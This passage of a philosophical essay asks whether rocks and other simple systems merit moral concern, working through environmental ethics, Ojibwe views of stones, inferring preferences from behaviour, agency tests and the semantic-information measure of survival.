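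Hill also imagines an opponent who spends his holidays hiking and photographing wildflowers, but who thinks that if all sentient beings died tomorrow, we might as well blow up the plants too. Hill replies that people who take joy in something usually come to cherish it. They keep a memento of a happy occasion, and in time they value the memento itself and not just its power to remind them. They want it to survive, though they don't believe it has feelings or Moore's kind of value. Hill suspects that people who never cherish things in this way are also less likely to be grateful to other people.

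Mementos are good evidence that concern for a rock need not be contradictory. A woman who cherishes a pebble from a beach where she was happy can want it to stay whole while accepting that it has no interests.

Hill's argument does less to show that such concern is justified, because his reason for recommending concern for the rock is about us. If people who pave their gardens turned out to be as humble and grateful as everyone else, the reason would disappear. Hill offers no evidence that they aren't, and he allows that there are exceptions. Valuing mountains in order to improve one's character is also somewhat self-defeating, since it again measures the mountains by their relation to oneself. And the argument applies only to some rocks, since levelling a mountain may reveal arrogance, but nobody would judge a hiker's character by a single kick at a stone.

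### Williams on human values

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1995), in *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is for whom conservation is a question. Williams answers that it is a question for human beings, because only they can discuss it and adopt policies, so the answers must express values that human beings can live by. The second is whose interests those values serve, and Williams sees no reason why the answer must be "only ours".

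Williams thinks people dislike the sight of a ruined landscape because they think it is blighted, so the badness of the damage can't be reduced to their distaste, as some economists might try to do. A guarantee that nobody would ever find out about the damage would not cheer people up, and it would be no improvement if they stopped caring.

Williams is equally doubtful about attributing interests to natural things. If a tree has interests, it has an interest in recovering when it is sick, but he thinks that neither a sick tree, just as such, nor the interests of HIV make any claim on us. A biocentrist will reply that the tree does make a claim, though a weak one, and Williams does not argue the point at length. His deeper complaint is that people who look for such interests are trying to extend to nature the concern we have for each other. He calls this looking "in exactly the wrong direction",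 because nature matters to us partly as something outside our relations with each other.

Williams suggests that our restraint towards nature comes from what he calls Promethean fear, the fear of taking our relations to nature too lightly. It involves a healthy respect, like a climber's for a mountain. He offers this as speculation, and it explains where the feeling comes from more than it justifies it. He adds that a feeling so widespread is probably connected to much else that gives human life its significance, which is a reason not to discard it.

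On this account, the concern comes from humans but is about the rock, or the nature it belongs to. The account also ranks simple systems differently from the other views, on which a thermostat is if anything a better candidate for concern than a rock. If what matters is that nature is "something not made", a mountain has a claim on our restraint, a pebble has little claim because few people are in awe of pebbles, and a thermostat has none.

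Williams also points to a paradox. Conservationists want to preserve things that humans do not control, but preserving a wilderness is a way of controlling it. For example, a ranger who fences off a boulder to keep it wild is deciding what happens to it.

### A slashed painting

Suppose a vandal slashes a portrait. The damage is bad, but it isn't bad for the portrait, which has no interests. So it seems we can have reason to protect a thing even if nothing can be bad for it. If that is true of portraits, it could also be true of rocks.

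The obvious reply is that the damage is bad for everyone who would have enjoyed the portrait. We can test this by imagining that a fire destroys the portrait in a sealed vault that nobody will ever open. Many people will feel that the world has lost something, and others will feel that nothing important has happened. Hill gave up on Moore's test because of this kind of disagreement.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, took a position between the two. Baard (2025) explains in *Mary Warnock's Challenges to Rights of Nature* that Raz distinguished intrinsic value from ultimate value. A work of art is intrinsically valuable because it is more than a tool for producing something else, but its value still derives from what it contributes to people's well-being. Only beings with ultimate value can have interests that give others duties. We may have obligations to preserve a portrait, but on Raz's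 account we owe them to people. Korsgaard could accept most of this, since she thinks that whatever is good is good for someone. The museum case shows that a thing can be worth protecting without having a perspective of its own, but perhaps only because others have one, so it doesn't refute the argument from perspective.

Critics of the fourth position can add that I wrong someone when I fail in a duty I owe her, and it is hard to see how I could wrong a thing for which nothing can go badly. Alasdair Cochrane, who defends animal rights, accepts that vases and books can be in better or worse condition, but says that they "receive nothing" from it. On this view, we can have duties concerning a vase, but we don't owe them to the vase.

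A defender of this view can answer that value and benefit are different. Slashing a portrait makes it less valuable without making it worse off. We can explain why it should be repaired by pointing to the painted face, without mentioning any benefit to the portrait. A critic who insists that every reason to protect a thing must be a benefit to that thing assumes what he needs to prove.

This answer successfully defends concern about a rock, but it does not refute Cochrane's point. No one has shown that the vandal wrongs the *portrait* rather than its owners or the public. So defenders of the fourth position would do better to say that a rock can be worth caring about and drop the claim that we owe it anything, which would mean that the rock is not a moral patient.

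Defenders of this view also have to say what makes the rock valuable. An art critic can point to the painter's skill, and an admirer of Levine's rock can point to its shape and rarity. Most of the gravel on a driveway has no comparable features. If concern depends on the kind of value paintings have, it extends to only a few remarkable rocks.

### Legal rights for rivers

Lawmakers have given rights to some natural things without settling whether those things have interests. Ecuador wrote rights of nature into its constitution in 2008, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The idea owes much to the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who in 1972 set three conditions for a thing to count in law in its own right. It must be possible to bring legal action at the thing's behest, the court must take injury to it into account, and any relief must benefit it.

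These conditions seem to require interests, because a thing without interests cannot benefit from a court's help. Stone accepted that natural things have needs. He wrote that his lawn tells him it wants water, by yellowing and drying out, more clearly than "the United States" communicates with its Attorney General. Cochrane thinks that only beings with experiences have interests, so he would deny that the lawn has any.

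Baard defends a middle position drawn from the British philosopher Mary Warnock. She took a thing's interests to be whatever helps it become a good specimen of its kind. It is in a lawn's interest to be green, and a river's excellences include being clean and flowing strongly. She thought such interests give a thing some moral status but not legal rights. Her account works better for lawns than for rivers. She said that being clean and full of fish is "what rivers are for", but this more clearly benefits the fish than the river, and it is even harder to say what granite is for.

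Giving a river legal rights does little to show whether it has a good of its own. Stone pointed out that corporations can go to court although they have no intrinsic value, and Partridge would say that a corporation's rights are really those of its employees and shareholders. A river's legal rights could work the same way. But New Zealand's law also acknowledges the Māori people's relationship with the Whanganui and its importance to their identity, and some philosophers think ethics should start from such relationships.

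### Starting from a relationship

In her University of Oregon doctoral dissertation, *Nonlife, Ethics, and Earthly Relation*, Waldkoenig (2025) argues that environmental ethics has neglected rocks, glaciers, clouds and other non-living things. She blames a method that Nash named ethical extensionism, in which philosophers began with human beings and then extended moral concern to animals, plants and ecosystems, usually because these resembled things already thought to matter. Most, including Taylor, stopped at living things.

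Waldkoenig finds the same boundary even in writers who value whole ecosystems. Aldo Leopold, the American conservationist, judged actions by whether they preserved the integrity, stability and beauty of the "biotic community". Leopold knew that living things depend on water and soil, but Waldkoenig thinks wording like his still implies that the non-living parts of an ecosystem are less important.

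She also thinks the boundary does political harm. People have justified the domination of women, and of Black and Indigenous people, by likening them to inert matter. Waldkoenig thinks it is inadequate to reply that the comparison is false and its victims are human beings, because this leaves in place a class of things that anyone may exploit, and oppressors can go on assigning people to it. She may be right about the politics, but people can misuse a sound distinction, so this does not show that rocks deserve concern. Waldkoenig does not claim that it does, and says she is not trying to argue for the moral status of non-living things.

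She proposes starting with relationships instead. She draws on Tom Birch, who proposed in 1993 that we give everything moral consideration first, and only then find out what, if anything, our relationship with it requires. She also quotes the philosopher Brian Burkhart, who writes about a drum he made. His relationship with the drum differs from his relationship with the animals he eats or the people who sustain him, but he still treats it with respect, as a relative.

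This concern arises from the relationship between us and the rock. Birch's advice would have helped Helmut, who dismissed a woman's welfare because of her brown eyes before considering her at all. But someone could give a rock her full attention and conclude that their relationship requires nothing. Birch allows for this when he says "if anything", but he leaves it unclear what she should have been looking for. Burkhart's example is easier because he made the drum and has a history with it, whereas few people have a history with any particular stone.

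### Stones among the Ojibwe

Some Ojibwe people did have such histories. The American anthropologist Irving Hallowell did fieldwork among the Ojibwe of Manitoba in the 1930s and described their understanding of persons in *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960). The Ojibwe language divides nouns into two classes, which European scholars labelled animate and inanimate, and the word for stones is animate. Hallowell therefore asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are."

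The same man said that during a ceremony called the Midewiwin he had seen a big round stone roll around the tent, following the path his father had just walked. Hallowell explains that people took this as a sign of the leader's power, not as something the stone had chosen to do. In another story, a white trader dug up a large boulder in his potato patch and sent for John Duck, who led a similar ceremony. The trader said the boulder must belong to John Duck's pavilion. John Duck bent down, quietly asked the boulder whether it had ever been there, and reported that it said no.

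Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwe had no doctrine that stones are alive, and that they did not see stones in general as animate any more than he did. They allowed that a particular stone might be animate, and relied on experience to find out. Hallowell noted that John Duck treated the boulder as if it were a person, but did not infer that the Ojibwe regarded all such stones as persons.

In *If Not all Stones Are Alive…* (2017), the scholar of religion Graham Harvey takes the old man's answer as a guide to what a person is. He argues that the Ojibwe understand persons as beings that take part in relationships, with obligations on both sides, and that these beings need not resemble humans. Hunters should act respectfully even towards the animals they kill. The powerful beings whom the Ojibwe call "our grandfathers" give people blessings but expect something in return.

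In these terms, concern for a stone that is a person is concern for the stone's sake. This does not obviously support the view that a thing can deserve concern without having interests, because other-than-human persons can have wishes. Hallowell reports, for example, that the grandfathers enjoy hearing the sacred stories and often come to listen. An Ojibwe elder and Singer might therefore agree that a stone to which nothing matters has no claim on us but disagree about whether every stone is like that. The elder would also disagree with Tomasik, who gives a little moral weight to all matter. Nothing in Hallowell's account suggests that John Duck would have spoken to the other stones that the trader must have thrown out of his potato patch.

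## Whether behaviour shows that a system has preferences

A boulder can't tell us what it wants, so we can only watch what it does. It rolls downhill whenever it can, much as a thirsty animal heads for water, and this looks a little like wanting something. If behaviour like this is enough for a preference, rocks have preferences, and anyone who thinks that satisfying preferences matters morally has some reason to take rocks' preferences into account.

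### Dennett's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of attributing beliefs and desires on the basis of behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we start from what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if the clock is damaged. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

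The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. Dennett thinks it also works on clams and on chess computers, which won't take your knight if doing so would lose them a rook. One of his simplest examples is the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He also mentions an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be fooled into taking the second-best.

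Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, the system really is a believer, because that is all it takes to be one. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but says we can detect it only by using the strategy and seeing how well it works.

A rock does badly by this standard. We could predict its path by saying that it wants to reach the bottom of the hill, but we can use physics to predict both its path and its speed. The thermostat does only slightly better, since anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict its behaviour from the design stance.

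The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that even this attributed too much to thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) argues that we should explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only when this brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition. A fox may stalk a rabbit, dig for it or wait outside its burrow. The sights, smells and movements differ each time, but all of these behaviours are likely to get the fox a meal. Bennett contrasts this with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything the creature does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing.

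The thermostat fails the unity condition in the same way, because one rule about a temperature and a switch covers its behaviour. This is a better reason to deny that it has wants than its simplicity alone, because Bennett explains what extra complexity would have to do. He also points out that his condition does not favour animals over artefacts. A robot that found many unrelated ways to recharge itself could meet it. But the condition is only a test of when we are justified in attributing wants, and does not establish whether getting what it wants is good for the robot.

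### A rock on a slope

Suppose we try to infer a rock's preferences from its behaviour on a slope with a top, middle and bottom level. At each step the rock could in principle move up or down one level or stay where it is, but it always moves down until it reaches the bottom, where it stays.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies systems that learn to collect as much reward as they can, would call this rule the rock's policy. A reward is a number that represents how good an outcome is. Several different rewards fit the rock's policy.

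| Reward for being at the top, middle and bottom | How we assume the rock chooses | At the top | At the middle | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | Takes the best option | Moves down, since 1 beats 0 | Moves down, since 2 beats 0 and 1 | Stays, since 2 beats 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Takes any option, since all are equally good | Moves down | Moves down | Stays |
| 2, 1, 0 | Takes the worst option | Moves down, since 1 is worse than 2 | Moves down, since 0 is worse than 1 and 2 | Stays, since 0 is worse than 1 |

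A rock that rolls downhill may want to be low, may be indifferent, or may want to be high and make the worst possible choice every time. It would roll in exactly the same way in each case, but the right way to treat it would differ. Pushing it off a ledge would help it if it wanted to be low and harm it if it wanted to be high. Even a rock that wanted to be low might shatter when it landed, so a person who wanted to protect a rock's existence could not rely on the preference its rolling seems to reveal.

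The indifferent rock illustrates an old result in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a system's reward from its behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does, because no other behaviour would have earned more. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Stuart Russell (1998) and to Andrew Ng and Russell (2000).

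Watching a rock roll downhill cannot rule out that it wants to be at the top unless we assume that rocks choose sensibly, and watching the rock gives us no reason to assume this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this point. It represents an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. The paper shows that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy. The rock's behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward, including one for being at the top, if its planner makes it roll downhill whatever the reward is.

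Armstrong and Mindermann write about humans, not rocks. They show that knowing everything a person would do in every situation is not enough to tell what the person wants. Watching an agent in enough different environments can remove much of the uncertainty if the agent is known to be rational, but may not help if it might be irrational.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour does not settle what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both takes only a little extra code, so the explanation that a rock wants to be at the top is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to be low. The simplest accounts of human behaviour also include absurd ones, such as that a person wants nothing, or that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.

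Most of us would accept that people want certain things and often make mistakes, but this account is probably more complicated because it has to specify the mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

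People often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who make these judgements must share assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and how rational they are. Dennett's strategy relies on assumptions of this kind. He starts by attributing the desires a system ought to have, and for people his list begins with survival, absence of pain, and food. We can reasonably assume that a stranger has these desires because strangers are built much as we are. We have no similar basis for deciding what a rock ought to want, and if we assume that it wants to survive, we assume what a defender of rocks has to show.

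### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues argue not only that behaviour doesn't settle what a system's goals are, but also that whether the system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer has to make. They start from a definition that Di Paolo, Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde published in 2009, which says that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each of these conditions depends on a frame.

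The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example that shows how a system's boundary can be drawn in different places. A stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, we could draw a boundary around a thermostat alone or include the heater.

Abel and colleagues think that whether something is the source of its own action depends on which variables we use to describe the situation. A wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it does something, in a sense, but the source of the collapse seems to be the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's wingbeats seem to come from the bird. On their view, a different choice of variables could give a different answer.

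Goals are the easiest thing to attribute to simple systems. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as Dennett's suggestion that we attribute goals only where doing so is useful.

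Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count as adaptation. If any change in output counts, a working thermostat adapts, because it does one thing when the room is cold and another when it is warm. If the rule connecting temperature to the switch has to change, the thermostat does not adapt.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and give neither a precise definition of a frame nor a proof, but their examples are persuasive about how much an observer contributes. The physicist Rovelli reaches a similar view on different grounds in *Agency in Physics* (2020). A gas gets hotter when compressed, whether by a person pushing a piston or by wind driving air down a mountainside. Rovelli says we can call the person or the wind an agent because we are ignoring whatever caused them to push.

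Rovelli also builds a very simple model of a system that chooses. A hot body occasionally passes some heat to one of several parts of its colder surroundings. Which part receives the heat affects what happens next, so the hot body has selected one of several futures. Rovelli counts this as agency, but nobody would suppose that the hot body preferred the part it warmed.

### Whether our own preferences depend on an observer

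If goals depend on a frame, human goals presumably do too. Someone who defends moral concern for rocks could then say that a rock's preferences are as real as ours, because an observer supplies both.

Even if an observer has to adopt a stance to see preferences, it does not follow that the stance works equally well on everything. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen the platform, there is a right answer. Some choices of frame may also reveal patterns that others miss. *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett compares an Earthling who predicts people from their beliefs and desires with a Martian who charts every physical path. The Earthling's successful predictions would look like a miracle to an observer who lacked her strategy. Dennett concludes that there are patterns in human affairs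 that persist "with great vigor" through all kinds of physical disturbance. A rolling rock shows no such pattern, and talk of what it wants would add nothing to the Martian's physical explanation of its descent.

The claim that observers supply all preferences also has trouble explaining the observers' own preferences. People choose one frame over another because it serves their purposes. If those purposes exist only relative to a frame that someone else chose, the same is true of that person's purposes, and we never reach anyone whose purposes could explain the first choice. This seems to be a good objection to that extreme claim, but many human preferences could still be vague, with no fact settling exactly what some people want.

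Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not support the extreme claim either. They assume that a person has a reward of her own and show that an observer cannot discover it from her behaviour alone. It would follow that she has no definite preferences only if preferences consisted of nothing but behaviour. A woman with a broken arm wants the pain to stop, even though her behaviour also fits a model in which she enjoys the pain and chooses badly. It is more plausible that her groans are incomplete evidence of what she wants than that there is no fact about what she wants.

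Someone who thinks that preferences are only patterns of behaviour can reject this example, since it relies on what the woman feels. But they must then accept that there may be no fact about whether she wants the pain to stop, which is hard to believe. If behaviour is incomplete evidence, we learn very little from the rock's rolling, because so many goals fit it. (Similarly, Putnam's theorem fails to show that rocks have minds, because far too many programs fit a rock.) Incomplete evidence also means that we cannot prove a rock has no preferences just by watching it lie still.

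### Changing the surroundings

We can learn more by interfering with a system than by watching it. If we put a log across the rock's path, the rock stops against it, even if a short detour would take it to the bottom. If we open a window in winter, the thermostat keeps the heater on longer, so the room may stay near 20 degrees although more heat is escaping. If we move a bacterium's sugar to the other side of the dish, the bacterium finds its way there. Unlike the rock, the thermostat and the bacterium change what they do in a way that tends to produce the same result as before.

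A more demanding kind of interference changes the effects of the system's own actions. The table also includes a mouse, which can learn from such a change.

| System | Change in the surroundings | What the system does | Change in what its actions achieve | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | A log blocks its path | Stops against the log | The pipe that it happens to block gets wider | Does nothing to keep the water back |
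| Thermostat | Somebody opens a window | Keeps the heater on for longer | The heater now cools the room | Keeps switching it on, and the room gets colder |
| Bacterium | The sugar moves | Tumbles, then swims towards the sugar | It swims towards a chemical that it cannot use as food | Keeps swimming towards it |
| Mouse | The cheese moves | Learns to go to the new place | Ice usually makes it slide the wrong way | Learns to set off in the opposite direction |

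Opening a window makes a thermostat keep the heater on, which distinguishes it from a rock. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because a thermostat that hated 20 degrees and always chose the worst option would do the same. Interfering with a system can show that it changes its behaviour as needed to reach a certain state, which makes it reasonable to call that state a target, but not that reaching the target is good for the system.

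Some doubtful cases also pass the easier test. Lightning may strike a lightning rod instead of the roof, and a dammed stream rises until it can flow downhill by another route. A defender of rocks could reasonably ask why a thermostat should count as pursuing a goal when a stream does not.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn the more demanding kind of interference into a formal test. They want to identify agents in order to analyse the safety of AI systems, and they define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it stops the water only by accident.

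The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can set off to the left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being in the right-hand square and a 10% chance of being in the left-hand one.

If the mouse sets off to the right, it finds the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it sets off to the left, the probability is only 0.3, so it should go right. If somebody then moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if the cheese stays mainly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that changes direction in these cases, after enough trials to learn about the change, is responding to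 what its choice will bring about.

Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. If the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Its interest in the cheese does not depend in this way on any further result in the model.

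A thermostat on its own fails this test, as the rock does, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they generally count the process of training an AI system by reinforcement learning as an agent, but not the finished system if its policy can no longer change. A bacterium is probably like the thermostat, because it keeps swimming towards a useless chemical, although natural selection might eventually change its descendants. This fits the earlier point that an engine's end comes from its owner, but it is awkward for biocentrists, who need the bacterium's ends to be its own.

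The answer also depends on how we set up the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues need to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which it decides. They don't define what makes something a mechanism. One can write essentially the same model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version. This criticism is fair, and it supports what Abel and colleagues say about frames. But it does little to show that the rock is an agent, since it gives no reason to think that the rock would adapt to a wider pipe.

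Passing the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for being a moral patient. A firm passes if it would change its prices when its customers became more sensitive to price, but most people who worry about a firm are worried about its workers, owners or customers. A completely paralysed woman fails because no change in her surroundings will alter what she does, but she may be in severe pain and want it to stop.

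### Looking inside the system

The case of the paralysed woman suggests that we should examine how a system works inside. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* because outward behaviour can mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out its instructions.

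Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes. A Class I system responds only to its present input. A Class II system has internal states that record past inputs, so the same input can produce different responses, but the rule for combining past and present inputs stays fixed. In a Class III system, the system's responses change the rule itself, so the next rule depends on both the present rule and the present response. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though they don't think that being in Class III is enough.

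In simulations illustrating the classes, the Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Adding a mechanism that slowly adjusts the component's sensitivity in response to its recent activity puts it in Class III. When both versions received a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a steady value, while the adaptive one's rose.

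The thermostat is harder to classify. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are two names for the same kind of device. The "thermostat" in their simulation switches on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it is more like a timer. Either way, the thermostat falls short of Class III.

Even a rock may qualify as Class III, which requires that a system's present response help to determine its next rule. A hammer blow that cracks a rock changes how the rock will respond to the next blow. Kagan and colleagues could reply that the crack is only a stored state and that the laws of fracture never change. But the adaptive memristor also follows fixed equations, and we could treat its sensitivity as a stored state too. Whether something reaches Class III therefore seems to depend partly on what we call a state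 and what we call a rule. This is a problem for Kagan and colleagues, who argue against Abel and colleagues that agency would not be an objective feature of a system if it depended on the observer's frame.

Even if they could draw the line more sharply, it would not separate moral patients from everything else, as they accept. Class III includes a small electronic component, and they hold that a system needs conscious agency to have moral status. Sentientists would also require feelings, while Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would deny that consciousness is necessary. Neither dispute is about whether a system's rule can change.

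### Happening, aiming and preferring

When a rock rolls down a hill, we can describe the bottom as its goal, but nothing in the rock depends on whether it gets there. A thermostat aims at 20 degrees, at least if we count its designers' aims, because it measures how far the room is from that temperature and acts to reduce the difference. But whether the room was warm would also have to matter to the thermostat for it to prefer 20 degrees in a sense that gave us a reason to leave the window shut for its sake.

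People can aim at things without caring about them, as Quinn's radio man does. He would even pass the mouse's test if he learned to turn the knob the other way on a radio wired backwards. A prisoner who hopes it is raining on her garden at home cares about something without aiming at it.

Blocking a path or moving some cheese can help us learn what a system aims at. A cheap robot with a camera could learn to find cheese on an icy floor as well as a mouse does, and it would pass every test in the table. If the mouse minds going hungry and the robot does not, the difference must come from something other than how they find the cheese.

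## Whether anything in the environment matters to a system's survival

A mouse that never finds cheese will starve, but a robot that never finds any will keep looking. So perhaps the mouse differs from the robot because what it learns about its surroundings helps it survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this idea into a quantity that one can in principle calculate for any physical thing, including a rock.

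Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured how much we can learn about one thing's state from another's, and deliberately left out what the information means. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this correlation between two things syntactic information. A boulder scratched by a glacier carries syntactic information about the glacier, because a geologist can tell from the scratches which way the ice moved. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information, the part that means something to the system carrying it, as the part the system needs to go on existing.

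Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose survival because they wanted a goal that nobody has to assign from outside. An economist can work out what knowing tomorrow's share prices is worth to a trader, but only by assuming that the trader wants money. Unlike Varner, Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose not to rely on evolutionary history, because a theory based on it cannot apply to things that never underwent natural selection.

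### Viability and the value of information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert first measure how far a system still exists, which they call its viability. They use entropy, a measure of how uncertain we are about which state a system is in. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x, its entropy is S = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Its viability is V = −S, so viability is higher when we are less uncertain about the system's state.

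Entropy can serve as a measure of existence because there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive. By one estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium can be arranged in about 2^46,000,000 times as many ways as would make a living *E. coli*. If we know almost nothing about how the atoms are arranged, they almost certainly don't form a living bacterium. So a system has to keep its entropy low to stay alive.

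The second step is to compare two versions of events. In the first, we take a large number of systems in their actual surroundings and measure how viable they are after some period. In the second, we start with the same systems and surroundings but shuffle which goes with which, so that a system's state no longer carries any information about its surroundings. The value of information is the viability in the first version minus the viability in the second. If it is positive, the correlations between the systems and their surroundings were helping the systems survive.

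In one of three examples, Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine swapping rocks between fields and waiting a year. The rocks are no more likely to crumble into dust than they were before, so the value of their information is very low.

A hurricane is more active than a rock, since it runs on the energy that flows from warm ocean to cold air. But if we move a hurricane to another place with warm water and cold air, it will be in much the same condition an hour later, so the value of its information is also low.

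The third case is a bird that has hidden food around a forest and remembers where. If we move such birds to random places, their memories no longer match the locations of any food, and more of the birds die within the year. So the value of their information is high.

### An invented example

Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't give numbers for these three cases, but an invented example shows how the calculation works. A bird has hidden its food in one of two equally likely places. Its chance of surviving the winter is 0.9 if it looks in the right place and 0.1 if it looks in the wrong one. Being alive is a single state, while being dead is any of 1,024 equally likely states.

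The entropy is our uncertainty about whether the bird is alive plus our uncertainty about which dead state it is in if it has died. The second part is 10 bits (because there are 1,024, or 2¹⁰, dead states) multiplied by the chance that it has died.

A bird that remembers the right place has an entropy of 0.47 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.47 bits. If we scramble its memory, it looks in the right place only half the time, and its chance of surviving falls to 0.5. Its entropy is then 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 6 bits. The bird's memory contains one bit of information, since it picks out one of two places, and losing that bit lowers the bird's viability by about 4.5 bits.

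Suppose a rock has a 0.99 chance of staying whole wherever it is, and there are 1,024 ways for it to be dust. The table also includes a bird that remembers where its food is but always flies to the other place.

| System | Chance of surviving with correlations intact | Entropy (bits) | Chance of surviving with correlations scrambled | Entropy (bits) | Value of information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
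| Bird that goes to its food | 0.9 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 6.00 | 4.53 |
| Rock | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Bird that avoids its food | 0.1 | 9.47 | 0.5 | 6.00 | −3.47 |

The rock has the lowest entropy in the table and so the highest viability. It would rank above both birds if continued existence were all that counted. But its correlations with its surroundings contribute nothing to its viability.

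Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a slightly richer case, in which an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which of them contains food. This knowledge amounts to about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat food from a neighbouring place, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three places in the middle. Only about 1.37 of the bits affect its survival, and these are its semantic information. Knowing where the food was increased the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits. For an agent that moved away from the food, the same knowledge reduced its viability by about 13.7 bits.

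### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a more lifelike simulation. A forager burns fuel as it moves across a square field at a constant speed, and it dies when the fuel runs out. Pieces of food appear at random and decay if nothing eats them. The forager travels in a straight line until its sensor detects food within a certain distance, then turns towards the food and collects it once it is close enough.

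The researchers scrambled the forager's information by making its sensor less accurate. At a noise level of 0, the forager turned exactly towards the food, and at a noise level of 1 it turned in a completely random direction. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels, always starting the forager with half a tank of fuel. They measured viability by the forager's average lifetime instead of entropy.

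A little noise did almost no harm. The forager could sense food four times as far away as it could collect it, so it would still pass close enough to the food even if its heading was off by up to about 14.5 degrees, which corresponds to a noise level of about 0.08. Above that level, the forager sometimes missed its food, and its average lifetime fell steeply.

If the forager can collect food at a distance r and sense it at a distance R, the threshold is a noise level of (1/π) arcsin(r/R). At the threshold in these simulations, the sensor supplies about 3.6 bits of information about the direction of each piece of food, and further accuracy helps the forager little. Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold at several speeds and with three other ways of searching for food, including wandering at random until the sensor detected something.

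This is good evidence that one can separate the information a system needs to survive from the other information it has, at least in a simple simulation. Nothing a rock registers about its surroundings helps it persist. If one added noise to the scratches on a boulder in the same way, there would be no threshold, because the boulder would last as long with blurred scratches as with sharp ones.

### What the measure leaves out

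Whether a rock survives depends on its surroundings. It will last longer in dry sand than in a lava flow. But this doesn't give the rock any semantic information, because it can't respond differently to sand and lava.

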